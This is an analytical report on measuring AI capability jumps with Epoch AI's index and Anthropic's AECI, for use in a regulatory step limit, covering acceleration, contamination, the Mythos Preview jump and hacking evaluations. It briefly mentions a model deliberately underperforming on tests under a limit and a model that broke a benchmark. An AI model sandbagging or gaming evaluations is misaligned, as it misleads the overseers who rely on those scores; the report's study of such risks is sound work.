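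The number of abilities researchers find depends on what they test. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two analyses of language models from 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three abilities (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling), while Ilic found only one.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The choice of tests may also have affected the best-known finding from the index, that AI progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the frontier and estimated from the data the date where they met. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterward, or 1.95 times as fast. If a regulator set the permitted step at a year's normal progress, the step would be almost twice as large under the later trend as under the earlier one.

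This result is suggestive evidence at best. It narrowly missed the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set for declaring an acceleration. Their method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

Epoch AI attributes the change to reasoning models, which appeared a few months after the estimated break. A critic of the index suggests that the tests changed as well. Many new benchmarks came out from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. The newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones on average. On this account, the new tests gave reasoning more weight in the index, so a gain in reasoning now counts as a larger gain in general capability.

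Suppose all skills improved by 0.35 units a year until 2024, after which reasoning improved by 0.7 units a year and everything else continued at 0.35. An index that gave equal weight to reasoning and other skills would then rise by about 0.53 units a year. If nearly all the tests that can still distinguish frontier models were reasoning tests, the index would rise by almost 0.7. Progress did speed up in this example, but the index would make the change look more general than it was.

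The fitting method could add to the effect. The 2025 fit includes a penalty that pulls all slopes toward zero. When the critic removed such a penalty, the newer slopes were about twice as steep as the older ones, instead of 1.5 times. If the true ratio is two, the penalized fit overstates the capability gain implied by a given score gain on a newer test by about a third. If all the progress after April 2024 came from such tests, correcting this would lower the later pace from 0.689 to about 0.52 units a year, which would remove about half of the speed-up.

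Epoch AI checked the acceleration against three other measures. Progress also sped up on METR's time horizons and on an index built only from mathematics tests, but the WeirdML index followed a single straight line. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML didn't speed up because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

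The critic argues from the same results that a change of tests could have created a false acceleration in all three measures that agree. WeirdML had no such change because it is a single benchmark, and its slope is fairly shallow. The mathematics index did have one, since MATH Level 5 is its only main component from before 2024 and has a slope 30% to 40% lower than the others. METR's tasks come from several collections, and progress seems to speed up roughly where models finish the very short tasks and move on to longer ones.

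Both explanations fit all four measures, so more measures of the same kind won't settle the dispute. A better test would be a fixed set of questions outside mathematics and programming, ranging from easy enough to distinguish among 2022 models to hard enough to distinguish among 2026 models. Scores on tests of vision, writing or everyday knowledge should also start rising faster in 2024 if progress sped up generally, but continue at the old pace if the scale tilted. Epoch AI would like to include more benchmarks in these other areas, but few cover a wide enough range of models.

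Testers could also run the newer benchmarks on older models that are still available. This would provide more links between old and new tests, so the slopes would depend less on the penalty. For now, it seems likely that progress sped up in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check automatically and companies have concentrated their training. It is much less certain whether progress sped up in other fields.

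### Contamination, tuning and selective reporting

A measured step can also be too large because a model's scores overstate its capability. This can happen when test questions or answers get into the training data (contamination), when a developer tunes the model to the kind of task in a popular test, or when a developer publishes good results and leaves out bad ones.

Ho and colleagues looked for these effects by estimating model capabilities separately from two groups of recent benchmarks. At least one of eight large AI companies had reported a score on each of the nine benchmarks in the first group, and none had reported a score on the ten in the second. Estimated capabilities averaged 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that companies report. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result was not statistically significant. But 0.12 units is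 about three ECI points, and an error of that size would matter a great deal under a five-point limit, even though it hardly matters for a trend over several years.

The clearest evidence that contamination can distort distances between models comes from an economics paper, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026). It measured how fast the price of AI falls when capability is held constant, estimating capability from 4,605 benchmark scores by a method similar to the ECI's. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination hardly changed the ranking of the models (the two rankings correlated at 0.998), but it changed the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the 0.73 decline that Zhu reports.

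The price trend changed because the distances between models had changed, and a permitted step depends on the same distances. Zhu's result shows that a measure of distance can't be defended by showing that the order of models stays the same when some tests are removed, which is how developers often defend a leaderboard.

Contamination is hard to avoid when test makers reuse old material. *Measuring what matters*, a review of language model benchmarks, found that 38% of them reuse questions from existing benchmarks or exams. Hardy and colleagues found that who submitted a model to the leaderboard explained about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture did. Contributors use different training data and methods, so some of this variation surely reflects their skill, and some may come from tuning models to the tests.

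A model can also exploit a test without its developer's help. In October, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra had found a creative way to break Epoch AI's board game benchmark, which is part of the ECI.

Epoch AI guards against selective reporting mainly by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad. It also publishes detailed logs of its own runs, so outsiders can inspect the models' answers. In October it launched Benchmark Reviews, which audits the quality of benchmarks. Epoch AI concedes that none of this prevents tuning. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tune more aggressively than others. Those models' index values may be too high.

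### Incentives under a limit

All these safeguards are designed for developers who want high scores, and a limit would reverse that incentive. Developers would then have a reason to remove test answers from training data, which would be welcome. But they would also have a reason to report their worst results or none at all. A model could also deliberately perform below its ability during a test.

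A developer would want the new model to score low and the baseline model to score as high as possible, because a higher baseline lets the new model score higher without exceeding the permitted step. Contamination of the baseline model would therefore help the developer by making the next step look smaller.

If each model becomes the baseline for the next, a developer that understates every score by the same amount gains only one oversized step. Suppose the limit is five points and a developer hides three points of a new model's capability, which allows a true step of eight. The next model's reported score must be within five points of the understated one, so hiding three points again allows a true step of only five. To take eight-point steps every time, the developer would have to hide three points, then six, then nine, and the growing gap would be increasingly hard to conceal.

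Some of Epoch AI's current practices would still work under a limit. The index uses a model's highest score on each benchmark, so a few poor runs don't lower its result as long as somebody else has tested the model well. Companies would also still want to publish high scores to impress customers, and a regulator could treat any score a company publishes as the least its model can do.

A model needs at least four usable scores to receive an ECI value, so a company could prevent its model from getting one by withholding it from outside testers. A limit based on ECI would therefore have to treat a missing ECI value as a violation, or at least as a reason to delay the model.

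A limit would also give companies a new reason to influence the choice of tests. They now benefit from benchmarks on which their models do well, but they would come to prefer ones on which their next model is unlikely to improve much. A company about to release a much better coding model might argue, perhaps sincerely, that the index should include more vision tests.

### Secret tests, independent tests and renewal

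Secret tests are the usual remedy for contamination. EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026) reports that private tests and tests with unpublished answers make up 60% of version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which came out in October. Under a limit, companies would have little reason to train on the answers, but secrecy would still help because they would find it harder to influence a model's results on questions they had never seen. But outsiders can't check secret questions for errors, and a company barred from releasing a model will want to see the evidence. A regulator could let independent experts inspect the questions in confidence, and could publish each test when it is retired.

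Independent testing would probably do more than secrecy to prevent understated scores. An independent organization that tests both the baseline and the new model has no stake in the result and can make an equal effort with each. It would have to run every benchmark in the index itself, whereas Epoch AI now runs about a fifth of them. Internal benchmarks, such as those Anthropic adds to its own version of the index, would count only if the organization could rerun them.

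The regulator would also have to decide how often to change the tests. If the set is fixed, both models are scored on the same tests, and nobody can alter the size of a step by adding new ones. But within a few years, models would score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them. Updating the set keeps the index informative, though each update can distort its scale, as may have happened in 2024.

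As a compromise, the regulator could keep the basket fixed for each comparison and renew it between comparisons. It would choose the tests before anyone had tested the new model, and testers would run all of them on both models. At each renewal, testers would run the old and new baskets on the same recent models. If the same step measured five points on the old basket and seven on the new one, the regulator would know that the unit had changed and could adjust the limit. Statistical agencies link successive baskets of goods in much the same way when they measure inflation.

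Someone would still have to decide what the basket of benchmarks should represent. Epoch AI sets the weights by statistical fit, so they depend partly on which tests happen to exist. In its indexes for particular professions, Artificial Analysis weights each capability by how often it appears in real tasks in that field (*Capability Indexes Methodology*). A regulator could also state its weights openly, which would make them much easier to debate than fitted slopes. People could argue, for example, about whether coding deserves three times the weight of vision.

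The people who choose the tests should be independent of the companies whose models the tests measure, which is difficult in a small field. Google DeepMind paid for the research behind the ECI, and OpenAI funded FrontierMath. These ties don't show that the results are biased, but they would matter more if the index set a legal limit. A public body could choose the tests under published rules, and companies could comment but not vote.

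A regulator could also check how much its choice of benchmarks matters by recomputing a disputed step with many reasonable subsets. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it planned to let users select their own subset of benchmarks. If nearly all the regulator's subsets put the new model over the limit, the company could hardly blame the choice of tests. If the results were mixed, the regulator would need further evidence before blocking the model.

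## How Anthropic and METR have used an index to measure jumps

Anthropic and METR have come closest to using an index the way a step limit would require. Since April 2026 Anthropic has tracked its models on its own version of the ECI, and in November METR used the same numbers to estimate how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Both were studying the pace of progress, to find out whether AI had begun to accelerate AI research, and this required measuring the distances between successive models.

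### How Anthropic computes AECI

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, introduced the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. Anthropic applied Epoch AI's method to a dataset combining Epoch AI's public scores with its own internal ones, to put all the benchmarks on one scale of difficulty. The April version covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Each way of running a model, such as with or without step-by-step reasoning, counts as a separate model.

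Only a few benchmarks and models connect the internal scores with the public ones, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI values directly with public ECI values. An error in one of these links could shift the scores of Anthropic's models relative to those of other developers' models.

The anchors probably differ too. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, says he was told that Anthropic fixed the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 instead of the June version. The AECI values in the debate over limits on loss fit this account. GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart on AECI. Calculated from the capabilities in Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper, the gap would be 22 ECI points with the October version as the anchor and 18 with the June version. If Todd's account is right, an AECI point is worth about four-fifths of a public ECI point, so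 a five-point limit would allow a smaller step on AECI than on the public ECI.

Mythos Preview's value on the index is less certain than those of earlier models because most of the benchmarks lie below its level on the scale. Anthropic estimates the uncertainty by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how much the result depends on particular tests in Anthropic's collection, but not how it would change with tests that Anthropic doesn't track. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the selection of benchmarks.

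### The slope ratio

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots each model's best AECI value against time, leaving out any model that did not beat its predecessors. It picks one model as the break, fits separate lines to the frontier before and after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. If the frontier rose by 14 points a year before the break and 28 after, the slope ratio is 2.

The ratio depends on release dates as well as the size of the step. Suppose a new model scores eight points above the last one and the old trend was 14 points a year. If the new model comes out after two months, the later slope is 48 points a year and the ratio is 3.4. If the company waits seven months, the ratio is about 1 for the same step. A slope ratio can therefore catch a rapid series of small steps, which a permitted step would allow, but it can miss one large step after a long wait.

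The date assigned to a model is also partly a choice. Anthropic put an early version of Mythos Preview into internal use on February 24, six weeks before it published the system card. A limit that covered internal use would have to count from the earlier date.

### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic computed the ratio with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got results from 1.86 to 4.3. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, but the later line covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

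The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days after Mythos Preview's, includes a measure that is closer to a step. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and found a slope of about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line. Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above it, which is within the error bars.

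At 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points are about five months of progress and 1.0 point is less than one month. The excess in months does not depend much on the exact pace. Anthropic's first fit gave 15.7 points a year for the period up to Opus 4.6, and at that pace 5.8 points would be about four and a half months.

The excess over the trend is smaller than the step between models, because the trend already allowed for some improvement. On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 scores roughly 153 and Mythos Preview roughly 161, a step of about eight points. Two months of progress on the old trend would account for a little over two of those points. Mythos Preview would therefore have exceeded a limit of five points above the previous model by about three points, but a limit of five points above the trend by less than one. Anthropic describes the model's error bars as quite large.

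Opus 4.7 shows why a limit has to specify its baseline. It scored about 4.5 points below Mythos Preview, so it did not advance the frontier and had no effect on the slope ratio. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, from which Todd infers that it is about five times as large. Opus 4.7 was an ordinary upgrade over the previous Opus but a step backward from Anthropic's strongest model. Without a specified baseline, a company with several product lines could argue for whichever comparison suited it.

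Anthropic also checked whether its method had produced the jump. It removed groups of benchmarks and models, and it refitted the index using only the data available at each earlier release date, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. The upward bend remained in these checks, but its size varied considerably.

The jump did not trigger any numerical rule. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its set of voluntary safety commitments, the company must publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. This rule depends on the size of the step between models but gives no unit for measuring it, and Anthropic judges when the rule applies. The company kept Mythos Preview from general release mainly because of the model's hacking skill, and noted that the RSP had not required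 it to withhold the model.

### The same jump on the public index

The jump did not seem to show up on Epoch AI's public index. Epoch had not published a value for Mythos Preview when Todd compared the two indices, but outsiders estimated it at about 161, roughly on trend. Todd read AECI as showing that the model made about six months of progress in two months.

The outside estimate was a conversion of Anthropic's AECI values, so Mythos Preview had not been measured a second time. The converted value let people compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google, whereas Anthropic's chart compared it only with earlier Claude models. Todd had first guessed that the two indices contain different tests. He thought AECI had more coding and AI agent tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch AI's index depended more on mathematics. A reader then pointed out that the estimate was a conversion,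 and Todd agreed.

Both readings can be right. Todd notes that Anthropic had lagged behind on the public index, so Mythos Preview could be a large step for Anthropic and still be on the industry's trend for the best model. A limit measured from Anthropic's own previous model would have stopped it, while one measured from the industry's best model might have allowed it. The company's own model seems the better baseline if the aim is for a new model's faults to be familiar, because a developer knows far more about the faults of its own models than about those of its competitors' models.

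### Anthropic's explanation of the jump

An index can show that progress has sped up, but not why. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of its research. The most direct was that the people behind the advances said in interviews that they had not had significant help from the AI models available at the time. Anthropic kept the details secret because they would reveal its research, though it told external reviewers more.

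The second reason is that the slope leading up to Mythos Preview reflects the help that earlier models gave its developers. Any help Mythos Preview gave in developing its successors could not show up on the chart until those successors existed.

Third, Anthropic had asked technical staff how much more productive the new model made them, and their answers averaged about four times. It estimated that this gain would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It also estimated that doubling the pace would take a gain about ten times as large. Finally, Anthropic followed up several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own and found they were exaggerated.

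The third argument drew the most criticism. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the available evidence on acceleration extremely limited and asks Anthropic to publish its modeling or have third parties review it. Todd doubted the survey itself and cited an estimate by Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt that the true productivity gain was about 1.6 times, enough to speed up overall progress by a factor of perhaps 1.2. He thought the jump was more likely due to chance or an unusually large increase in training compute.

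METR (2026) had similar doubts about Anthropic's February risk report, which also relied on a staff survey. In its May review, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The survey was small and coarse, and Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

### METR's assessment of acceleration

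For a few months, the evidence seemed to fit a single jump. Opus 4.7 was back near the old trend line, and in August Anthropic described "Model 2", an internal model it did not plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* puts Model 2 only about 1.5 AECI points above Claude Mythos 5, or a little over a month of progress at the old pace. However, Model 2 scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understated Model 2's capabilities because Anthropic had not trained the model for a broad range of skills.

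From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's progress from inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment for the work.

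METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The main public evidence is AECI, which METR found had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

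If the earlier trend is 13.6 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 means a new pace of about 26 points a year, with a confidence interval of about 20 to 38. Mythos Preview exceeded the old trend by 5.8 points, which would be five months of progress at the old pace and less than three at the new one.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the measured acceleration was an artifact of poor early measurements. It also suggested that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the index underrates them relative to competitors' models.

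METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). But METR offered no decisive evidence on the cause, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out.

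METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information before publication, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list in general terms what it was not allowed to discuss. METR added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

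### One jump or a steeper line

A limit on step size based on the old pace would still make sense after a single jump, because later models would follow a line parallel to the old one, about six points higher. After a lasting change of slope, each year's progress would be larger, and the same limit would be much stricter relative to what companies can achieve.

Mythos Preview's score fit both a single jump and a faster pace of improvement, so only later models could show which had happened. If the pace had risen in October 2025 from 13.6 points a year to 1.9 times that, the frontier would have been about six points above the old line by April 2026, almost exactly where Mythos Preview was. By October 2026 it would have been about twelve points above the line, whereas a single jump would have left it at about six.

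Some of the strongest later models were unreleased in the months before METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models on METR's chart are consistent with one step at Mythos Preview and no change of pace before or after it. He thinks adding the internal models rules out that pattern. Adding them also raised the estimated ratio to about 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had given in an earlier system card.

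The conclusion is hard to check because it depends on data points from models that outsiders can't test. METR saw Anthropic's scores for these models but did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves. An outsider who doubted the change in slope would have to wait for Anthropic to release models of similar strength.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, drew a more dramatic conclusion from the same chart in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra used the ratio to infer how much help researchers must be getting. Progress depends on both training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.

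New methods, in turn, depend on both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labor must grow by the square of the increase in methods. Cotra puts this at about four to nine times, given uncertainty about the speed-up. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff now informally report a gain of about twelve times.

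Cotra's figure is much lower than Anthropic's April estimate that doubling the pace would take a roughly fortyfold gain. The two estimates rest on different assumptions about how labor, ideas and compute combine, and AECI can't show which is right. Cotra's calculation also assumes that the acceleration comes from AI, which is the part of METR's case for which the public evidence is most uncertain.

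### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

The number in Anthropic's policy applies to the pace of AI progress. Under the version in force when Mythos Preview appeared, a model crossed the threshold if it could either replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost or automate AI research enough to dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Acceleration from more staff or compute did not count, because Anthropic wanted to detect an early feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development.

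The version in force since July sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress", as Cotra summarizes them:

1. Anthropic observes, or expects, overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

An index can help assess only the first condition, and AECI doesn't settle whether that condition is met, because METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2. The answer also depends on the earlier pace used for comparison. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, but if progress was faster than average during some sustained part of that period, the policy's ratio would be lower than 1.9.

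The July wording of the second condition seems to require only that the acceleration as a whole be plausibly due to AI. A strict reader could object that if AI accounts for 80% of an acceleration from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is less than double. Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

At the start of November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, five days after METR's report, it said it had met the threshold. It based this claim on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The claim is therefore a forecast, which a later AECI value could show to be wrong.

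Meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to assess and address the threat of automated research. The April card gives an example of such a duty for a different threat, early misalignment, which already applied to Mythos Preview. Anthropic therefore published a separate assessment of that risk and of its safeguards. The threshold does not cap the next model's gain over the last one. A company could meet it and then take a step of ten AECI points, provided it carried out the duties that the policy attaches to the threshold.

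### A number from private tests

Anthropic has continued to report AECI since April, including in a section of the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. These publications are valuable because the company disclosed a jump that invited uncomfortable questions, warned about its uncertainty, and later let outsiders examine the underlying data.

Nobody outside Anthropic can compute AECI, because most of its benchmarks are internal, although Epoch AI's method is public and anyone can apply it to public scores. Anthropic uses whatever capability tests it happens to track. This avoids picking tests to suit a result, but Anthropic concedes that it is also a form of selection. If the company mainly tracks the skills it is trying to improve, AECI will tend to rise faster than an index of other skills would. A company could also change its set of tests between two models, and outsiders would not know how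 much this changed the measured step.

The August risk report shows how much can depend on what a company chooses to publish. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a speed-up factor of just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

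METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. The two disagreed about whether the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold and how openly Anthropic had described the evidence.

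Outsiders can partly check the size of a step by testing public models. In METR's tests of such models, Kinniment and colleagues found that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Other testers can repeat this work, but it can't reveal a step that a company has taken internally and not yet released. To check that step, a regulator would need the right to test unreleased models itself and to publish enough of the results for others to verify the step's size.

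## Sharp gains in dangerous domains

AECI and the public ECI both measure general capability, but the harms regulators fear would come from specific skills, such as hacking, biology or AI research. A limit on general gains restrains those skills only to the extent that they improve along with general capability.

### How an average dilutes a leap

Suppose an index has 40 benchmarks, all with a slope of 1. A model scores 50% on 39 of them and 20% on the last, a hacking test, and these scores fit the index's formula exactly. Its successor gets the same scores on the 39 tests but 80% on the hacking test. The log-odds of the hacking score rise by 2.77, but with every benchmark's difficulty and slope held fixed, a least-squares fit puts the successor's capability only about 0.04 units above the first model's.

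A higher capability would bring the prediction for the hacking test closer to 80%, but it would make the other 39 predictions too high, so the best compromise barely changes it. If the successor also scored one percentage point lower on each of the other 39 tests, its index value would not rise at all.

The contrast is just as large in ECI points. If every benchmark had the slope that Epoch AI gives WeirdML, the step would be about 35 points measured by the hacking test alone and half a point measured by the index.

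Real indices dilute a leap somewhat less, because saturated tests have little influence on a frontier model's value. If only ten of the 40 tests, including the hacking test, still distinguished the models, the same leap would raise the index by 0.18 units, or about 2.3 points with WeirdML's slope. A five-point limit would still allow it. If the index has no hacking test, the leap doesn't directly affect it.

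### Epoch AI's domain indices

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch puts them on the general scale by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimating each model's capability from its scores in that domain alone. If the imaginary index had a hacking version based on tests like the one above, the successor would gain the full 2.77 units on it.

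The benchmarks keep their places on the general scale, so domain values can be compared directly with general values. A model with a math value of 160 and a general value of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general value of 160, and less well on other tests. A model needs scores on at least two benchmarks in a domain to get a value for that domain.

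The method can't show how fast a whole domain is improving, because it scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Suppose all companies' models began to improve twice as fast at mathematics as at everything else. Mathematics scores would rise steeply with general capability, but the fit would give those tests steeper slopes, so the math index would still rise at the general pace. A domain index can therefore identify a model that is unusually good at hacking for its general level, but it could miss a rapid improvement in hacking across all models.

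The mathematics and software indices use subsets of the general index's benchmarks. The Cyber ECI adds many hacking tests that the general index lacks, presumably because the general collection has too few for a reliable estimate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the first version, built from about fifteen benchmarks. Most tested exploit development, which means using a known weakness in software to make it do something unauthorized. Only one focused on defense. No unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find weaknesses in source code, the other skill an attacker needs.

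The data behind the Cyber ECI are patchy. Epoch AI took many scores from companies' system cards and read others off published charts. Some tests give a model one try at each task, while others allow 8 or 16. Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest achievable score on some tests. It treats 65% as a perfect score on ExploitGym, a set of 898 real vulnerabilities, because the test's makers think a model can fully exploit only 60% to 70% of them.

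### General and hacking gains in the same releases

On the Cyber ECI, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected security teams in April 2026 was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

Mythos Preview's general capability was about five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend on AECI, but the outside estimate of its score on the public index put it roughly on the industry's trend. The public index is the better comparison with the Cyber ECI, because both cover several companies' models. This comparison suggests that Mythos Preview stood out more in hacking than in general capability, though the general figure is only a conversion and the cyber estimate has a wide interval.

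Much of the hacking gain appeared between two versions of the same model. An early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking, and the April version was much stronger. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested the early version and then a newer one, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. On the harder range, the April version succeeded in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed in all ten. Epoch AI could not include this result in the Cyber ECI because AISI had not published the average number of steps completed.

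Two Chinese releases allow a comparison on individual tests. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

| Release | Coding test | Change in log-odds | Hacking test | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 4.6% to 28.3% (Terminal Bench 3.0) | 2.10 | 24.4% to 54.4% (ExploitBench) | 1.31 |
| Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55.95% to 61.2% (Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon) | 0.22 | 33.3% to 81% (in-house exploit test) | 2.14 |

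According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than expected, with the largest gains in the later stages of an attack, and held back its weights for two weeks. But the model's coding score rose even more in log-odds. So GLM-5.3 looks like a large step in general ability to work as an agent, which a broad index might well have registered.

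Kimi K3.1 Pro looks more like a model that improved sharply only at hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the open model would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. A version trained on the uncut data solved 90.5% of the exploit tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

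The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it erased only about a quarter of the gain over K3 in log-odds. The rest of the gain probably came from better coding, planning and persistence, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Moonshot measured a success rate of 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model. The removal therefore kept K3.1 Pro, at 81%, just below a system that attackers could already download, although its step over its predecessor remained very large.

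The general gain is harder to establish. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a rise of about five percentage points on the company's internal coding test, but also consistent gains in every domain. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training after pretraining, so the step between them would have been zero under a limit on pretraining loss.

In the table, the hacking gain looks ten times as large as the coding gain, but part of the difference could come from a steeper slope on the exploit test. Comparing the gains properly would require general and cyber index values for both versions of Kimi. Still, the case shows that a company can report a modest coding gain and a 48-point hacking gain for the same release.

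Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day in May 2025, and they scored 72.5% and 72.7% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Their system card describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet averaged 25% of the available marks, those who also had Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%. The groups were small, with margins of error above ten points, and Opus 4 was ahead on some other general tests, but the coding benchmark alone would have shown no step between the two models.

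The closest example in AI research is Anthropic's Model 2, which scored only slightly higher than Mythos 5 on AECI but did much better on the test of whether a model can substitute for the company's researchers.

### How well general capability predicts dangerous skills

Dangerous skills draw heavily on ordinary ones. A hacker, like any programmer, has to read unfamiliar code, plan, and recover from mistakes. If general capability largely determines how well a model hacks, a limit on general capability will restrain hacking too. Such a limit can also use more and better tests than are available for any single domain.

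The best-known evidence comes from *Safetywashing* (2024), in which Richard Ren and colleagues combined models' scores on general benchmarks into one number and compared it with the models' results on many safety tests. Many of those results closely followed general capability. They warned that companies could therefore present ordinary progress as progress in safety. The study also included questions about knowledge useful for building weapons, and more capable models tended to answer more of them correctly. This supports a limit on general capability, although the models are now old and answering questions is much easier than carrying out an attack.

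Newer scores for agents show a similar pattern. NIST, the US standards agency, tested seven models on several benchmarks, including two hacking tests, Cybench and CVE-Bench. CVE-Bench asks models to exploit flaws in web applications. In NIST's results for these models, CVE-Bench scores correlated slightly more closely with scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified (0.88) than with scores on Cybench (0.80). Their correlation with scores on the science test GPQA was 0.58.

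With only seven models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.88 runs from about 0.4 to nearly 1, and the interval for the correlation of 0.58 includes zero. Even with a correlation of 0.88, predictions of the CVE-Bench score from the coding score would typically be off by about eight percentage points.

Open-weight models also trail closed ones by similar distances in hacking and in general capability. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* bases that estimate on GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on the Cyber ECI. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months, or 8 ECI points, in general capability. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 8 points take about seven months, so it isn't clear that open models are further behind in hacking than in general capability.

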